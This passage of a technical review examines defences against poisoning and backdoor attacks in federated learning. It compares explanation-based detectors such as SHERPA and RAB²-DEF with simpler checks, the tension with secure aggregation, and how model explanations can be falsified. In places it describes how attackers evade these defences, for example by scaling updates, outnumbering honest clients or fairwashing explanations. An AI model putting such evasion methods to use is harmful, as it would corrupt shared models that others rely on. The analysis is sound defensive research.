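PATE's guarantee also covers only the labels and the student, not the votes. In the version that *SEDML* describes, whoever counts the votes sees them unencrypted, so a curious server could still run the attacks on individual clients' predictions. To protect clients from the server, the system would have to hide the votes with cryptography or have the clients add noise before sending them.

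## How do explanations reveal a manipulated model?

Explanations are best at revealing a client that has trained on widely mislabelled data, because its model relies on clearly different features from the other clients' models. Two defences built on this idea, SHERPA and RAB²-DEF, removed most attackers and kept most honest clients in their own tests. There is less evidence that explanations reveal backdoors, and an early study of an attack on a single image found almost no visible difference in the explanations.

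### What the server compares

The shared hypothesis is that a poisoned model relies on different features from an honest client's model, even if it is just as accurate. A server that holds the clients' models can run them all on the same reference inputs, compute the attributions, and look for a client whose attributions differ from the rest.

A linear model shows how this can work. If the features are independent, the SHAP attribution of feature $i$ is

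$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_i$ its average value. For an input whose three features all lie one unit above average, the attributions equal the weights. Suppose two honest clients have attributions of (2, 1, 0) and (1.8, 1.1, 0.1), while a third client has (0.2, 0.1, 2.5). These sum to 3.0, 3.0 and 2.8, so the three models make nearly the same prediction. But the cosine similarity between the two honest clients is 0.995, and between the first honest client and the third it is 0.09.

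As with distillation, a backdoor may leave no trace on clean inputs. Suppose the third feature is a trigger, and an attacker's model has weights (2, 1, 5) while an honest model has weights (2, 1, 0). On a clean input, the third feature has its usual value, so the two models' attributions are identical. Explanations of clean inputs can therefore reveal a backdoor only if the attacker's training has also changed how the model uses ordinary features.

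Explanations can also differ between models that nobody has manipulated. *FedXCrop* (2026) compared heatmaps from two models that recognise crop diseases, one trained centrally and one through federated learning. Neither model had been attacked, yet for a grape leaf with black rot, one heatmap concentrated below the centre of the leaf and the other spread across the centre. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) suggests that such differences can arise because clients with different data push the shared weights in different directions, which can change the features the model learns. A defence has to distinguish these differences from those caused by an attacker.

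### SHERPA: explanations sorted by class

Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, in *SHERPA*, use the class labels to make that distinction. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks one or more reference inputs. These can come from its own data or from a generator, or they can be random values.
2. It computes SHAP values for every client's model and every class. For MNIST digits, this gives ten maps of 784 values per client for each reference image.
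3. It groups all the maps with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Alharbi and colleagues apply to weights. Honest clients' maps for the same class should land in the same cluster.
4. It checks which classes each cluster contains. If a cluster mixes maps for different classes, every map in it adds one point to its client's suspicion score.
5. It excludes the clients whose scores reach the average for that round and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to their scores.

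A client that trained on random labels has not learned which pixels make a 3 look like a 3. Its ten maps are scattered in a similar way, so they fall into one cluster with ten different labels.

Sandeepa and colleagues tested two kinds of label poisoning. In random poisoning, the attackers replace the correct labels with random ones. In targeted poisoning, they change labels to a chosen class or swap two classes. The researchers did not test backdoors with a trigger pattern. The table gives results for random poisoning by 10 of 20 clients. NSL-KDD and 5G-NIDD are records of network traffic, which the models classified as either normal or one type of attack.

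| Dataset | Attackers detected | Honest clients wrongly flagged | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SHERPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 0% | 87.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 6% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| NSL-KDD | 98% | 24% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 5G-NIDD | 86% | 16% | 99.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

SHERPA flagged many more honest clients on the two traffic datasets, probably because they have only two classes, which leaves fewer maps to compare. More reference inputs can help. On a task that labeled celebrity photos as male or female, SHERPA classified 56% of clients correctly with one reference photo and 94% with five. However, the traffic experiments already used ten reference inputs.

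Losing honest clients barely affected accuracy in these tests. It could matter more if the excluded clients held rare data, and the experiments did not vary how much the clients' data differed.

Removing poisoners can also protect privacy. In one experiment, three of ten clients labelled everyone with black hair as male. If an honest client trained on photos of black-haired women, the model shifted back towards the right answer, and the attackers looked for that shift to detect such photos. They were right 85.2% of the time, and 31.6% after the server removed the poisoners. The other scores reported after the removal match those of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so the attackers apparently learned nothing then.

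### When most clients are malicious

SHERPA's best-known result is 98% detection accuracy with 80% of clients poisoned. Most defences fail at that level because they rely on an honest majority, whereas SHERPA looks for clusters with mixed labels, whatever their size.

Suppose 16 of 20 clients train on random digit labels and the server uses one reference image. The attackers' 160 maps form a large cluster containing all ten labels. The four honest clients' maps form ten small clusters with one label each. Each attacker gets 10 points and each honest client gets none, so the average score is 8 and only the attackers reach it.

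The 98% is the share of all clients that SHERPA judged correctly. It caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest clients. Flagging every client would have scored 80%. The same experiment included MOAT, a defence from 2021 that also uses SHAP values. The table gives the share of attackers caught, then the share of honest clients wrongly flagged.

| Clients poisoned | SHERPA | MOAT |
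|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% / 0% | 40% / 30% |
| 30% | 100% / 0% | 27% / 23% |
| 50% | 100% / 0% | 44% / 58% |
| 80% | 100% / 10% | 70% / 50% |

As Sandeepa and colleagues describe it, MOAT converts the attributions into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average, and flags clients beyond a threshold. This method fails as the number of attackers grows. Suppose honest clients give some feature an attribution of 2 and attackers give it 0. With two attackers among ten clients, the average is 1.6 and the standard deviation 0.8, so the attackers' z-score is −2 and the honest clients' is 0.5. With five attackers, the z-scores are −1 and 1, and no threshold on their size can separate the two groups. With eight attackers, the z-scores are −0.5 and 2, so the honest clients are the outliers.

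That doesn't explain MOAT's poor results with only 10% of clients poisoned. Sandeepa and colleagues say that its threshold is hard to choose, and they don't report the value they used, so a better setting might have improved its results. In other MNIST experiments with half of the clients poisoned, SHERPA caught 85% or 90% of attackers instead of all of them.

SHERPA's scoring rule works less well against attackers who change labels consistently. In a demonstration, three of ten clients swapped the labels 1 and 7. Their maps for "1" clustered with the honest clients' maps for "7", and vice versa, which is useful evidence for a human investigator. But the published rule gives a point to every map in a mixed cluster, including the honest ones. All ten clients have two maps in mixed clusters, so every client's score equals the average, and the pseudocode, taken literally, would exclude them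 all.

The researchers' code may handle this differently, for instance by following the most common label in each cluster. That would solve the problem for three attackers, but it would again assume an honest majority. If eight of ten clients swapped the labels, the mixed clusters would show that the clients disagree but not who is right. The result with 80% poisoned therefore depends on the attackers labeling inconsistently, as they do with random labels.

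Using the average as the threshold can also penalise honest clients. If 20 honest clients take part and two of their maps for different classes happen to share a cluster, those two clients get one point each. Both scores exceed the average of 0.1, so the server excludes both clients.

### RAB²-DEF: similarity to the other clients

Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024), in *RAB²-DEF*, rank clients by how closely their explanations match everyone else's. The server runs each client's model on a validation set of 2,000 to 8,000 images and computes a local linear explanation for each image. It then calculates the average cosine similarity between client $i$'s explanation and those of the other clients, and adds up the results over all the images to get a total $f_i$. The client's gap from the best-scoring client is

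$$X_i = \max_j f_j - f_i.$$

The server excludes clients with large gaps, gives double weight to those with the smallest gaps, and averages the models. To set the cutoff, the researchers assume that the gaps follow an exponential distribution and apply a standard rule for outliers, the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. With $\bar{X}$ as the mean gap, this gives

$$(\ln 4 + 1.5 \ln 3)\,\bar{X} \approx 3.03\,\bar{X}.$$

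The number of exclusions can therefore change from round to round, and the defence doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are. But under the same exponential assumption, the server would exclude $e^{-3.03} \approx 4.8\%$ of honest clients even if nobody attacked. The paper reports no run of the defence without an attack, so the actual rate of these wrongful exclusions is unknown.

The mean also includes the attackers' own gaps, so many attackers can raise the cutoff enough to protect themselves. Suppose honest clients have an average gap of 1 and attackers a gap of 20. With two attackers among 20 clients, the mean is 2.9 and the cutoff is 8.8, so the server excludes both attackers. With eight attackers, the mean is 8.6 and the cutoff is 26, so the server keeps all eight and probably every honest client too. No more than a third of any set of non-negative numbers can exceed 3.03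 times their mean, so RAB²-DEF can never exclude more than a third of the clients in a round. That is far fewer than it would need to remove in SHERPA's hardest test.

The researchers tested the defence on Fed-EMNIST (handwritten digits divided by writer), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The backdoor's trigger was a small black cross or white square. Each cell in the table gives the results for FedAvg, DDaBA (the same team's earlier defence, which ranks clients by accuracy) and RAB²-DEF, in that order.

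| Measure | Fed-EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when attackers flip labels | 42.1% / 98.5% / 98.6% | 36.6% / 88.3% / 88.4% | 14.4% / 85.0% / 85.1% |
| Accuracy when attackers send random weights | 9.9% / 96.5% / 96.7% | 10.2% / 87.3% / 87.5% | 9.9% / 86.3% / 86.0% |
| Attack success rate of the backdoor | 100% / 27.4% / 1.0% | 99% / 31.4% / 0.9% | 99% / 28.9% / 0.9% |

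Ranking by explanations did no better than ranking by accuracy against the two untargeted attacks, but it made a large difference against the backdoor, which hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. A plain median of the weights also kept the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, so the attack was not hard to stop.

The experiments appear to have included five attackers. RAB²-DEF excluded an average of 4.4 to 5.0 of them per round in the untargeted attacks and 4.2 to 4.7 in the backdoor attack, so it sometimes accepted an attacker's update. If the attackers scaled up their updates, as the paper's description of backdoors suggests, one accepted update could have been enough to implant the backdoor. The paper doesn't explain why the missed attackers did no lasting harm.

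RAB²-DEF's clearest advantage over DDaBA was that it excluded fewer honest clients with skewed data, of which there were apparently also five. During the backdoor attack, it wrongly excluded an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 of them per round, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for DDaBA. In one example, a handwritten 0, an ordinary client's map followed the outline of the digit, a skewed client's map followed it less clearly, and the attackers' maps were mostly scattered over the image. A model trained on too few zeros may often misclassify them while still relying on the right part of the image.

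These low rates of wrongful exclusion all come from runs with attackers present, and they might be higher without attackers. In the example with two attackers, the cutoff is 8.8 and the honest clients' average gap is 1, so an honest client would almost never exceed the cutoff. Without the attackers, the cutoff would drop to about 3.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also report that skewed clients ended up with much more accurate models than under DDaBA, for example 85.2% compared with 70.1% for the backdoor on CIFAR-10. However, they assumed that an excluded client keeps only its own local model. A server could exclude a client's update and still send that client the shared model, which would remove much of this difference.

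### Tracking explanations over time

A server can also look for clients whose explanations look abnormal over several rounds. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) scores how stable each client's SHAP values are in industrial networks. Honest clients averaged 0.89 and Byzantine ones 0.42. Zheng's *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* flags a client only if its heatmaps look suspicious in several rounds, which should reduce false alarms. This method detected every attacker without flagging an honest client on SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-100, with both IID and non-IID data, though the attacks may have been easy to spot.

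*Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) uses counterfactual explanations instead of attributions. A counterfactual is a version of the input with the smallest plausible change that would alter the model's prediction. Suppose honest models classify tumours as malignant from 20 millimetres, but a manipulated model does so only from 35 millimetres. Both classify a 15-millimetre tumour as benign, but the counterfactual is a 20-millimetre tumour for the honest models and a 35-millimetre tumour for the manipulated one.

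Each client trains a small network that generates counterfactuals along with its classifier. The server runs both on its own data and plots the clients on two planes. One shows which inputs each model gets wrong, and the other shows how far apart the clients' counterfactuals are. An operator can follow the clients across these planes from round to round. In the experiments, an attacker who added noise to the model moved at random around the global model, while one who reversed the gradient kept moving in the opposite direction to it. These movements can suggest what kind of attack is under way.

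The accompanying defence, Federated Behavioural Shields, turns the positions into weights. A client's weight is proportional to

$$\big(1-\min(\|e_k\|, 1)\big) \times \frac{1}{\bar{d}_k},$$

where $e_k$ is its position on the error map, with zero as the ideal, and $\bar{d}_k$ is the average distance between its counterfactuals and the other clients'. The defence also averages the scores over several rounds, so an honest client doesn't lose its influence because of one bad round.

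The counterfactual part alone reduces an attacker's influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose five honest clients are all at distance 1 from one another and an attacker is at distance 4 from each of them. The attacker's share of the average falls from 17% to about 7%. The error part can reduce that share to zero, but only if the attacker's model performs badly on the server's data.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested this combination of counterfactuals and error rates on medical records and small sets of images, with non-IID clients and four untargeted attacks. It generally did better than the median, trimmed mean and Krum, and beat the median by up to 10 percentage points when attackers flipped labels. The exception was the reversed-gradient attack on MNIST, where the trimmed mean did better. With no attack, counterfactuals alone often did better than the combination, because honest clients with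 unusual data can have high error rates. The experiments did not include backdoors, which error rates would do little to reveal.

For MNIST, the counterfactuals described changes to the model's internal signals rather than to the image. The server could still compare them, but a person could not read them as explanations. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) moves further from explanation by comparing activation maps, which show how strongly a layer responds but not how much that response contributes to the prediction.

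### Using explanations to choose what to compare

*AGRAMPLIFIER* (Gong, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations to choose which parts of an update an existing robust aggregation rule should examine, rather than comparing the explanations themselves. The server applies Grad-CAM to each client's model on a small set of clean images and ranks the feature maps in the last convolutional layer by their weights. It keeps only the gradients for the highest-ranked maps, and the robust rule checks those for outliers. Keeping the top half worked best. Another variant, which uses no explanations, divides the update into patches and keeps the largest value in each.

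The tests used 50 clients, 30% of them malicious. In one attack, the attackers split a backdoor trigger into four parts. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 85.6% of the time without a defence and 15.1% of the time with a rule that checks updates on validation data. Adding the patch method to the rule reduced the success rate to 5.3%, and adding Grad-CAM instead reduced it to 3.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, the patch method did better, with a rate of about 3% compared with 10% for Grad-CAM. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing fewer numbers, whether or not an explanation is used to select them.

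Gong and colleagues think Grad-CAM helps because the important features are likely to contain the trigger. But the server computes the importance on clean images, which contain no trigger, so this can't be the whole explanation. The results for their other backdoor attack are harder to use because four of the Grad-CAM figures are identical for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which suggests a copying error.

Explanations can also expose a model that a malicious server has altered. *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes* (2025) looks for layers designed to reconstruct a client's private inputs. Such a layer responds strongly to the input but contributes little to the prediction, so the method flags layers with high gradients and low relevance to the output.

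### Why an early study saw almost no difference

In the first well-known test of explanations in this setting, described in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained two models on Fashion-MNIST, one with ten honest clients and one with nine honest clients and an attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker tried to have one particular sandal classified as a sneaker without adding a trigger to the image. The researchers applied several explanation methods to both models, including layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-based heatmaps. They found the results "nearly visually indistinguishable" and took this as evidence that explanation methods are fragile.

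That finding rests on one image, whose heatmaps the researchers compared by eye. The image came from the set that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify, so the two models presumably gave it different labels for what looked like the same reasons. The similar heatmaps are therefore a more serious problem for the hypothesis than they would be on an unrelated image.

Several differences help explain why later studies had more success. The attacks in the SHERPA experiments changed many labels, which forces a model to treat whole classes differently, whereas changing the answer for a single sandal may require only a slight shift in the boundary between sandals and sneakers. The later defences also measure differences numerically, often over many images, and can detect patterns too faint to see in one heatmap.

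Perhaps most importantly, Bhagoji and colleagues compared global models, while the later defences examine each client's model before averaging. An attacker who scales up an update to survive averaging sends a model that differs from the honest ones much more than the intended global model does. Suppose ten clients count equally, the nine honest ones have weights (2, 1, 0), and the attacker wants a global model of (2, 1, 0.3). The attacker then has to send (2, 1, 3). For an input one unit above average on every feature, the resulting global model's attributions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the honest ones, compared with only 0.60 for the attacker's own model.

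This may also explain some of RAB²-DEF's success against backdoors, since a scaled-up model could produce scattered heatmaps even if the backdoor itself left no trace on clean images. An attacker with more clients or more rounds needs less scaling and would be harder to detect. SHERPA, RAB²-DEF and Federated Behavioural Planes were not tested against an attack on a single image, so Bhagoji and colleagues' result still holds for such attacks.

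## What do explanation checks add to simpler checks, and what do they require?

There is no good evidence that explanation checks catch more attackers than detectors that use no explanations. In the one direct comparison, SHERPA was less effective at limiting an attack than older rules such as Krum and the median, though that test had problems. Explanations could give a person reasons to examine before excluding a client, but nobody seems to have tested whether these reasons lead to better decisions. Explanation checks also require the server to have access to every client's model and suitable reference inputs, and they usually need more computation.

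### Detectors that use no explanations

Backdoor training often changes a few layers of a network much more than the rest. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, therefore find the five layers on which the clients' updates disagree most and cluster the clients on those layers alone. A second check, which draws on earlier rounds, readmits some of the suspects. (The paper describes the score behind this check as high for honest clients, but the algorithm readmits clients with low scores, so one of the two must be a mistake.)

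*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, which reduces each update to 28 numbers, such as its length, its direction relative to the other updates and the share of the change in the last layer. FedMAST also checks pairs of numbers that are normally related. For example, an attacker who keeps an update small overall may have to concentrate the change in the late layers.

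*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' behaviour instead of their weights. The server runs each model on 100 clean inputs per class and records in a table how much its outputs differ for every pair of inputs. An honest client's digit classifier gives similar outputs for two 3s and very different ones for a 3 and a 7. The server then compares these tables across clients and removes outliers until none remain. This method is the closest alternative to an explanation check because it needs the same access to the models and the same kind of reference inputs.

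Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, simulate drones that train a shared detector of fake GPS signals. The server takes known fake signals and replaces one measurement, such as signal quality, with a value typical of real signals. A model with a backdoor tied to that measurement will miss many more of the altered signals than the other models do. If $d_{i,f}$ is the share that client $i$'s model still recognises after the server replaces measurement $f$, the client's suspicion score is

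$$s_i = \max_f\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{m_f - d_{i,f}}{\mathrm{MAD}_f + \epsilon}\Big),$$

where $m_f$ is the median share across clients, $\mathrm{MAD}_f$ is the median distance from $m_f$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Scores above 2 reduce a client's influence.

Suppose the median client recognises 40% of the altered signals, the typical distance from that figure is 2 points, and an attacker's model recognises 10%. The attacker's score is 15. If the honest clients have more varied data and the typical distance is 20 points, the same attacker scores 1.5 and goes undetected.

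The experiments showed the same pattern. When clients had similar data, the server flagged all 72 contributions from compromised clients and only 1 of 288 from honest ones. When the share of fake signals ranged from 19% to 59% across clients, it flagged 8% of the compromised contributions. When that range widened to 12% to 72%, it flagged none.

The table sets these results beside those of the explanation checks.

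| Defence | Uses explanations | Test | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Yes | Random labels, 10 of 20 clients malicious | 86–98% | 0–24% |
| RAB²-DEF | Yes | Backdoor, apparently 5 attackers | 84–94% | 4–6% of clients with skewed data |
| FedMAST | No | Six backdoor attacks, 1 to 4 of 10 participants malicious, $\alpha=0.9$ | 92–100% | 4–24% |
| FedSurrogate | No | Three backdoor attacks, 4 of 20 malicious, $\alpha=0.5$ | 99–100% | 1–9% |
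| Representational dissimilarity | No | Backdoor, up to 4 of 10 malicious, $\alpha=0.9$ | 97–100% | 0–3% |
| Behavioural probing | No | Backdoor, 2 of 10 malicious, IID | 100% | 0.3% |

None of the four papers on detectors without explanations compares its detector with an explanation check, and comparing figures from separate papers is a poor substitute for a direct test. For example, Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 against an attack that splits the trigger among several clients, and the backdoor succeeded 2% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues tested FLAME on the same dataset against the same kind of attack, but with twice the proportion of attackers, and the backdoor succeeded 90% of the time.

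Some individual results also call for caution. FedMAST's models reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 0.27 million weights, which is surprising because networks of that size usually reach 91% to 93% even when they train on all the data in one place. In the GPS experiments, the server's replacement value was the same value the attackers used as their trigger. Multi-Krum also stopped that backdoor almost completely when it was set for the true number of attackers, though it failed when there were more attackers than it was set for.

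Researchers have mostly tested the two families of defence against different attacks. SHERPA's tests used false labels, while the others mainly used triggers. Zhang and colleagues did test false labels, with attackers who relabelled 1s as 7s on MNIST. Their method caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest clients with non-IID data. Comparing predictions may therefore be enough, at least for this kind of attack.

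### The one direct comparison

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested SHERPA alongside Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and CONTRA, which weights clients by reputation and the similarity of their updates. Ten clients trained on non-IID splits ($\alpha=0.5$) of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or news articles, and between 20% and 80% of them swapped two labels. Of the five defences, SHERPA did the least to limit the attack. On news articles it kept slightly higher accuracy than the other four, but its results varied a lot. All five failed once more than half of the clients were malicious, although SHERPA had withstood 80% malicious clients in its own tests with random labels.

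SHERPA's scoring rule, as published, gives honest clients the same penalty points as attackers who consistently swap two labels. This is a more likely cause of SHERPA's poor results than the one Xiong and colleagues suggest, which is that SHAP relies on sampling and can miss important features.

The comparison is still weak evidence, because it comes from a paper promoting a rival defence, FedLAD, whose success is hard to explain. FedLAD discards any model that is a weighted sum of the others. Ten separately trained networks with millions of weights are almost never exact weighted sums of one another, so FedLAD should normally discard no models and match plain averaging. Yet the paper reports that FedLAD beat all five alternatives, so something else in the experiments probably made the difference.

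### Does an explanation justify excluding a client?

Sandeepa and colleagues argue that a server should be able to give understandable reasons for excluding a client, and that attributions can provide them. If an honest model recognises a 3 by its curves and a client's model does not use them, an operator can see from the attributions what is wrong. The distance between two weight vectors does not give the operator a comparable explanation.

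Good reasons for flagging a client matter because many flagged clients may be honest. In one CIFAR-10 test where 20% of clients were malicious, FedSurrogate caught 99.8% of attackers and wrongly flagged 9.1% of honest clients. At those rates, about 73% of flags would be correct. If only 2% of clients were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only 18% of flags would be correct.

A check can also repeatedly reject updates from the same honest clients. In one experiment with skewed data ($\alpha=0.3$), FedMAST rejected the updates of five honest clients 83% of the time, compared with 19% for the others, although the mix of classes in their data was not unusual. Subramanian and colleagues think these clients' natural variation resembles an attack. An explanation check might have shown that their models relied on sensible features, but nobody has tried this.

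Attributions show what a model relies on, but not why. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image, and most of the hospital's patients have the same disease. A model trained there without tampering may learn to associate the mark with the disease, and its heatmaps would then highlight the corner. A model with a backdoor triggered by a pattern in that corner could produce the same heatmaps.

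SHERPA's clusters can give more specific evidence, as with the clients that swapped the labels for 1s and 7s. Unusual data alone would rarely cause such a mismatch, but a coding error in the client's records could. The mismatch is therefore evidence that the labels are wrong, but not that the client is malicious.

A server can reasonably exclude a harmful update whatever its cause, but banning a hospital or accusing it of sabotage requires evidence of intent, which attributions can't provide. The server needs less justification if it uses a milder response than exclusion. FedSurrogate, for instance, replaces only the suspicious layers of a flagged model with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result 30% of the normal weight.

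No one seems to have published an experiment on whether people make better exclusion decisions with these explanations. Such an experiment would have to include both attackers and honest clients with unusual data, and compare operators' decisions with and without heatmaps. Bhagoji and colleagues' near-identical heatmaps suggest that people could easily miss a narrow attack.

Simpler checks can also give understandable reasons. For example, behavioural probing can show that a client's model stops recognising fake signals when one measurement looks normal. An engineer could verify this directly by running the model on a few altered signals. Probing resembles a small part of a SHAP calculation, since both involve changing a feature and measuring the effect, but the probes test something chosen for the task.

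### What reference inputs does the server need?

According to Sandeepa and colleagues, SHERPA can use random values or all zeros if the server has no trustworthy data, but neither is a safe substitute. SHAP measures how a prediction changes from a baseline, so if the baseline and the input are both all zeros, every model gets attributions of zero.

An explanation check that uses real inputs can also miss an attack if those inputs don't cover the behaviour the attack changed. In one demonstration, attackers labelled every digit as a 3. When the reference image was a 3, the attributions from their models looked much like those from an honest client's model. The difference became clear only when the researchers used a 6.

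Detectors that compare behaviour without explanations also need reference inputs. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 for a ten-class task. Behavioural probing worked as well with 600 trusted records as with the original 6,000. But when the researchers mislabelled 30% of the records, the method flagged only 83% of compromised contributions, down from 100%.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) presents FeRA, a method that looks for models whose internal signals vary unusually little, on the theory that a reliable backdoor requires consistent behaviour. FeRA needs only 64 inputs, which don't have to resemble the clients' data.

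FedMAST and FedSurrogate examine only the updates, so they need no reference inputs. This is an advantage for a server that coordinates hospitals and holds no scans of its own. However, FedMAST has to recognise clients from one round to the next, and its main experiments started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. Without that record, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the backdoor succeeded about 20% of the time. It rejected all 98 later malicious updates. FedSurrogate needs a clear majority of honest clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 2% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but reached 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

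### How much computation does SHAP need?

Exact SHAP values require the model's prediction for every possible combination of features. The GPS detector has ten features, so each input has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and about $10^{236}$ combinations, so the server has to approximate the SHAP values.

One approximation adds the features in a limited number of random orders. Each order takes one run for the baseline and one for each added feature. With $N$ clients, $R$ reference inputs, $P$ orders and $F$ features, the total is

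$$N \times R \times P \times (F+1)$$

runs per round. The number of classes doesn't matter here, because each run gives the scores for all of them. For 20 clients, one MNIST image and ten orders, the total is $20 \times 1 \times 10 \times 785 = 157{,}000$.

Sandeepa and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based version, which averages the gradient over points sampled between a baseline and the input. The number of runs depends on the number of points and classes rather than the number of pixels. The table assumes 200 points per class.

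| Check on 20 MNIST models | Runs per round |
|---|---|
| Predictions on 100 images per class | 20,000 |
| SHAP with gradients, one image | 40,000, forwards and backwards |
| SHAP with ten random orders, one image | 157,000 |
| SHAP with ten random orders, five images | 785,000 |

For comparison, a training step takes roughly three times as long as a prediction, so if the clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images, one pass over all of them takes about as much computation as 180,000 runs. Sampled SHAP on one image would therefore take nearly as much computation as a full pass of training by all the clients, and a single server would have to do it. SHERPA may need fewer reference images than a method that compares predictions, but it doesn't save computation.

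The server could score patches instead of pixels. Dividing each image into 49 patches would reduce the number of runs from 157,000 to 10,000, though coarse patches might hide a small trigger.

Measured times show the same pattern, but they come from different hardware and models. In Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ten clients, training took 58 minutes with SHERPA and 44 with the median, a difference of about 21 seconds per round. But their timings are noisy, and on CIFAR-100 both Krum and the trimmed mean took longer than SHERPA. Representational dissimilarity took 5.6 seconds per round on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, and FedMAST added about 2.7 seconds with ten participants. Behavioural probing took 0.04 seconds with ten clients and 0.14 with 40, on a network of only 3,329 weights.

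### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual models that these checks need to inspect. In a simple version, two clients whose weights are 3 and 5 agree on a random number, say 7. The first adds it and the second subtracts it, so the server receives 10 and −2. The sum is still 8, but neither number reveals a client's weight. A network with such masked weights would produce meaningless predictions and attributions.

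Bonsignori (2026) notes in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* that most explanation methods assume central access to the model or its training data. Simpler checks also have an access problem. Mai, Yan and Pang point out in *RFLPA* that existing poisoning defences generally need to read each client's update, and this includes all four detectors without explanations. An operator who turns off secure aggregation to look for attackers gives a curious server the chance to attack clients' privacy.

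Explaining only the shared model would avoid the conflict, but it would not identify the attacker.

Researchers have already built and tested systems in which clients check the shared model without using explanations. In BaFFLe, clients run the shared model on their own data, compare its errors in each class with those of earlier shared models, and vote on whether to accept it. Nobody has to see an individual client's model. But if the shared model is rejected, the server can't tell whose update was responsible, and it has to discard the honest clients' work too. When Zhang and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 40% of clients malicious, the attack success rate still averaged more than 45%. Its checks were also slow, taking from 18 seconds per round on MNIST to 354 on a text task.

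FLShield has trusted participants test the updates on their own data. In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, it caught at most a third of the attackers in 11 of 12 tests. It also moves the privacy problem to the participants who examine the updates.

Clients could instead explain their own models and send only the attributions, but the server would have to trust them. Jedrzejczak and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that gives more weight to clients that report higher accuracy. Attackers who exaggerated their accuracy raised the backdoor's success rate by 30 percentage points over honest training, compared with 24 points under FedAvg. The experiment didn't include attackers who reported their accuracy truthfully, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the exaggeration.

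Another option is trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can run the checks without letting the server's operator see the models. Obioma and colleagues say that FeRA could use it to extract the models' internal signals, but they did not use it in their own system, so its overhead in this role is unknown.

The server could also compute on encrypted or divided data. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of a model and jointly calculate a result that none could calculate alone. Mai and colleagues propose a framework that combines secure aggregation with a defence against poisoning, and Chandran, Önen and Schneider use multi-party computation to address the conflict between secure aggregation and filtering.

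Under this kind of protection, an explanation check would probably take much more computation than comparing updates, though nobody seems to have measured it. Measuring the similarity of two updates mainly takes multiplication and addition, which suit computation on shares. SHAP requires running whole networks, including steps that are harder to compute on shares, and the MNIST example above would need 157,000 such runs in every round.

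## Can an attacker manipulate the explanations, and do explanations leak data?

An attacker can change a model's explanations while leaving nearly all of its predictions the same. In one simulated federation, malicious clients did this to the shared model. In another, they distorted a shared explanation by submitting false ones. Neither study tested whether a client can deceive a server that computes the explanations itself. Explanations can also leak private data, mainly when they reach someone who doesn't already have the model's weights.

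### Why predictions do not fix explanations

Suppose two features in a dataset are always equal. One model has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first feature, and another has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the second. Both make identical predictions for every real record, so testing on real data can't distinguish them. But if both features average zero, a SHAP calculation that treats them as independent gives the record (3, 3) attributions of (3, 0) under the first model and (0, 3) under the second.

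The two models differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (3, 0). Explanation methods depend on such inputs because a gradient measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed, and SHAP replaces features separately.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If inputs have $D$ features but real data vary in only $d$ independent directions, the data determine the model's gradient only in those $d$ directions. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it on all the data but whose explanations match a target the attacker chooses, with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ (after rescaling). If 784-pixel images varied in only 14 independent directions, the error would be at most about 0.018.

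In their example, a bank's loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax, which is always 40% of income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is then always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model's score without changing any decision. The weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so in the explanation, decisions appear to depend only on income and tax.

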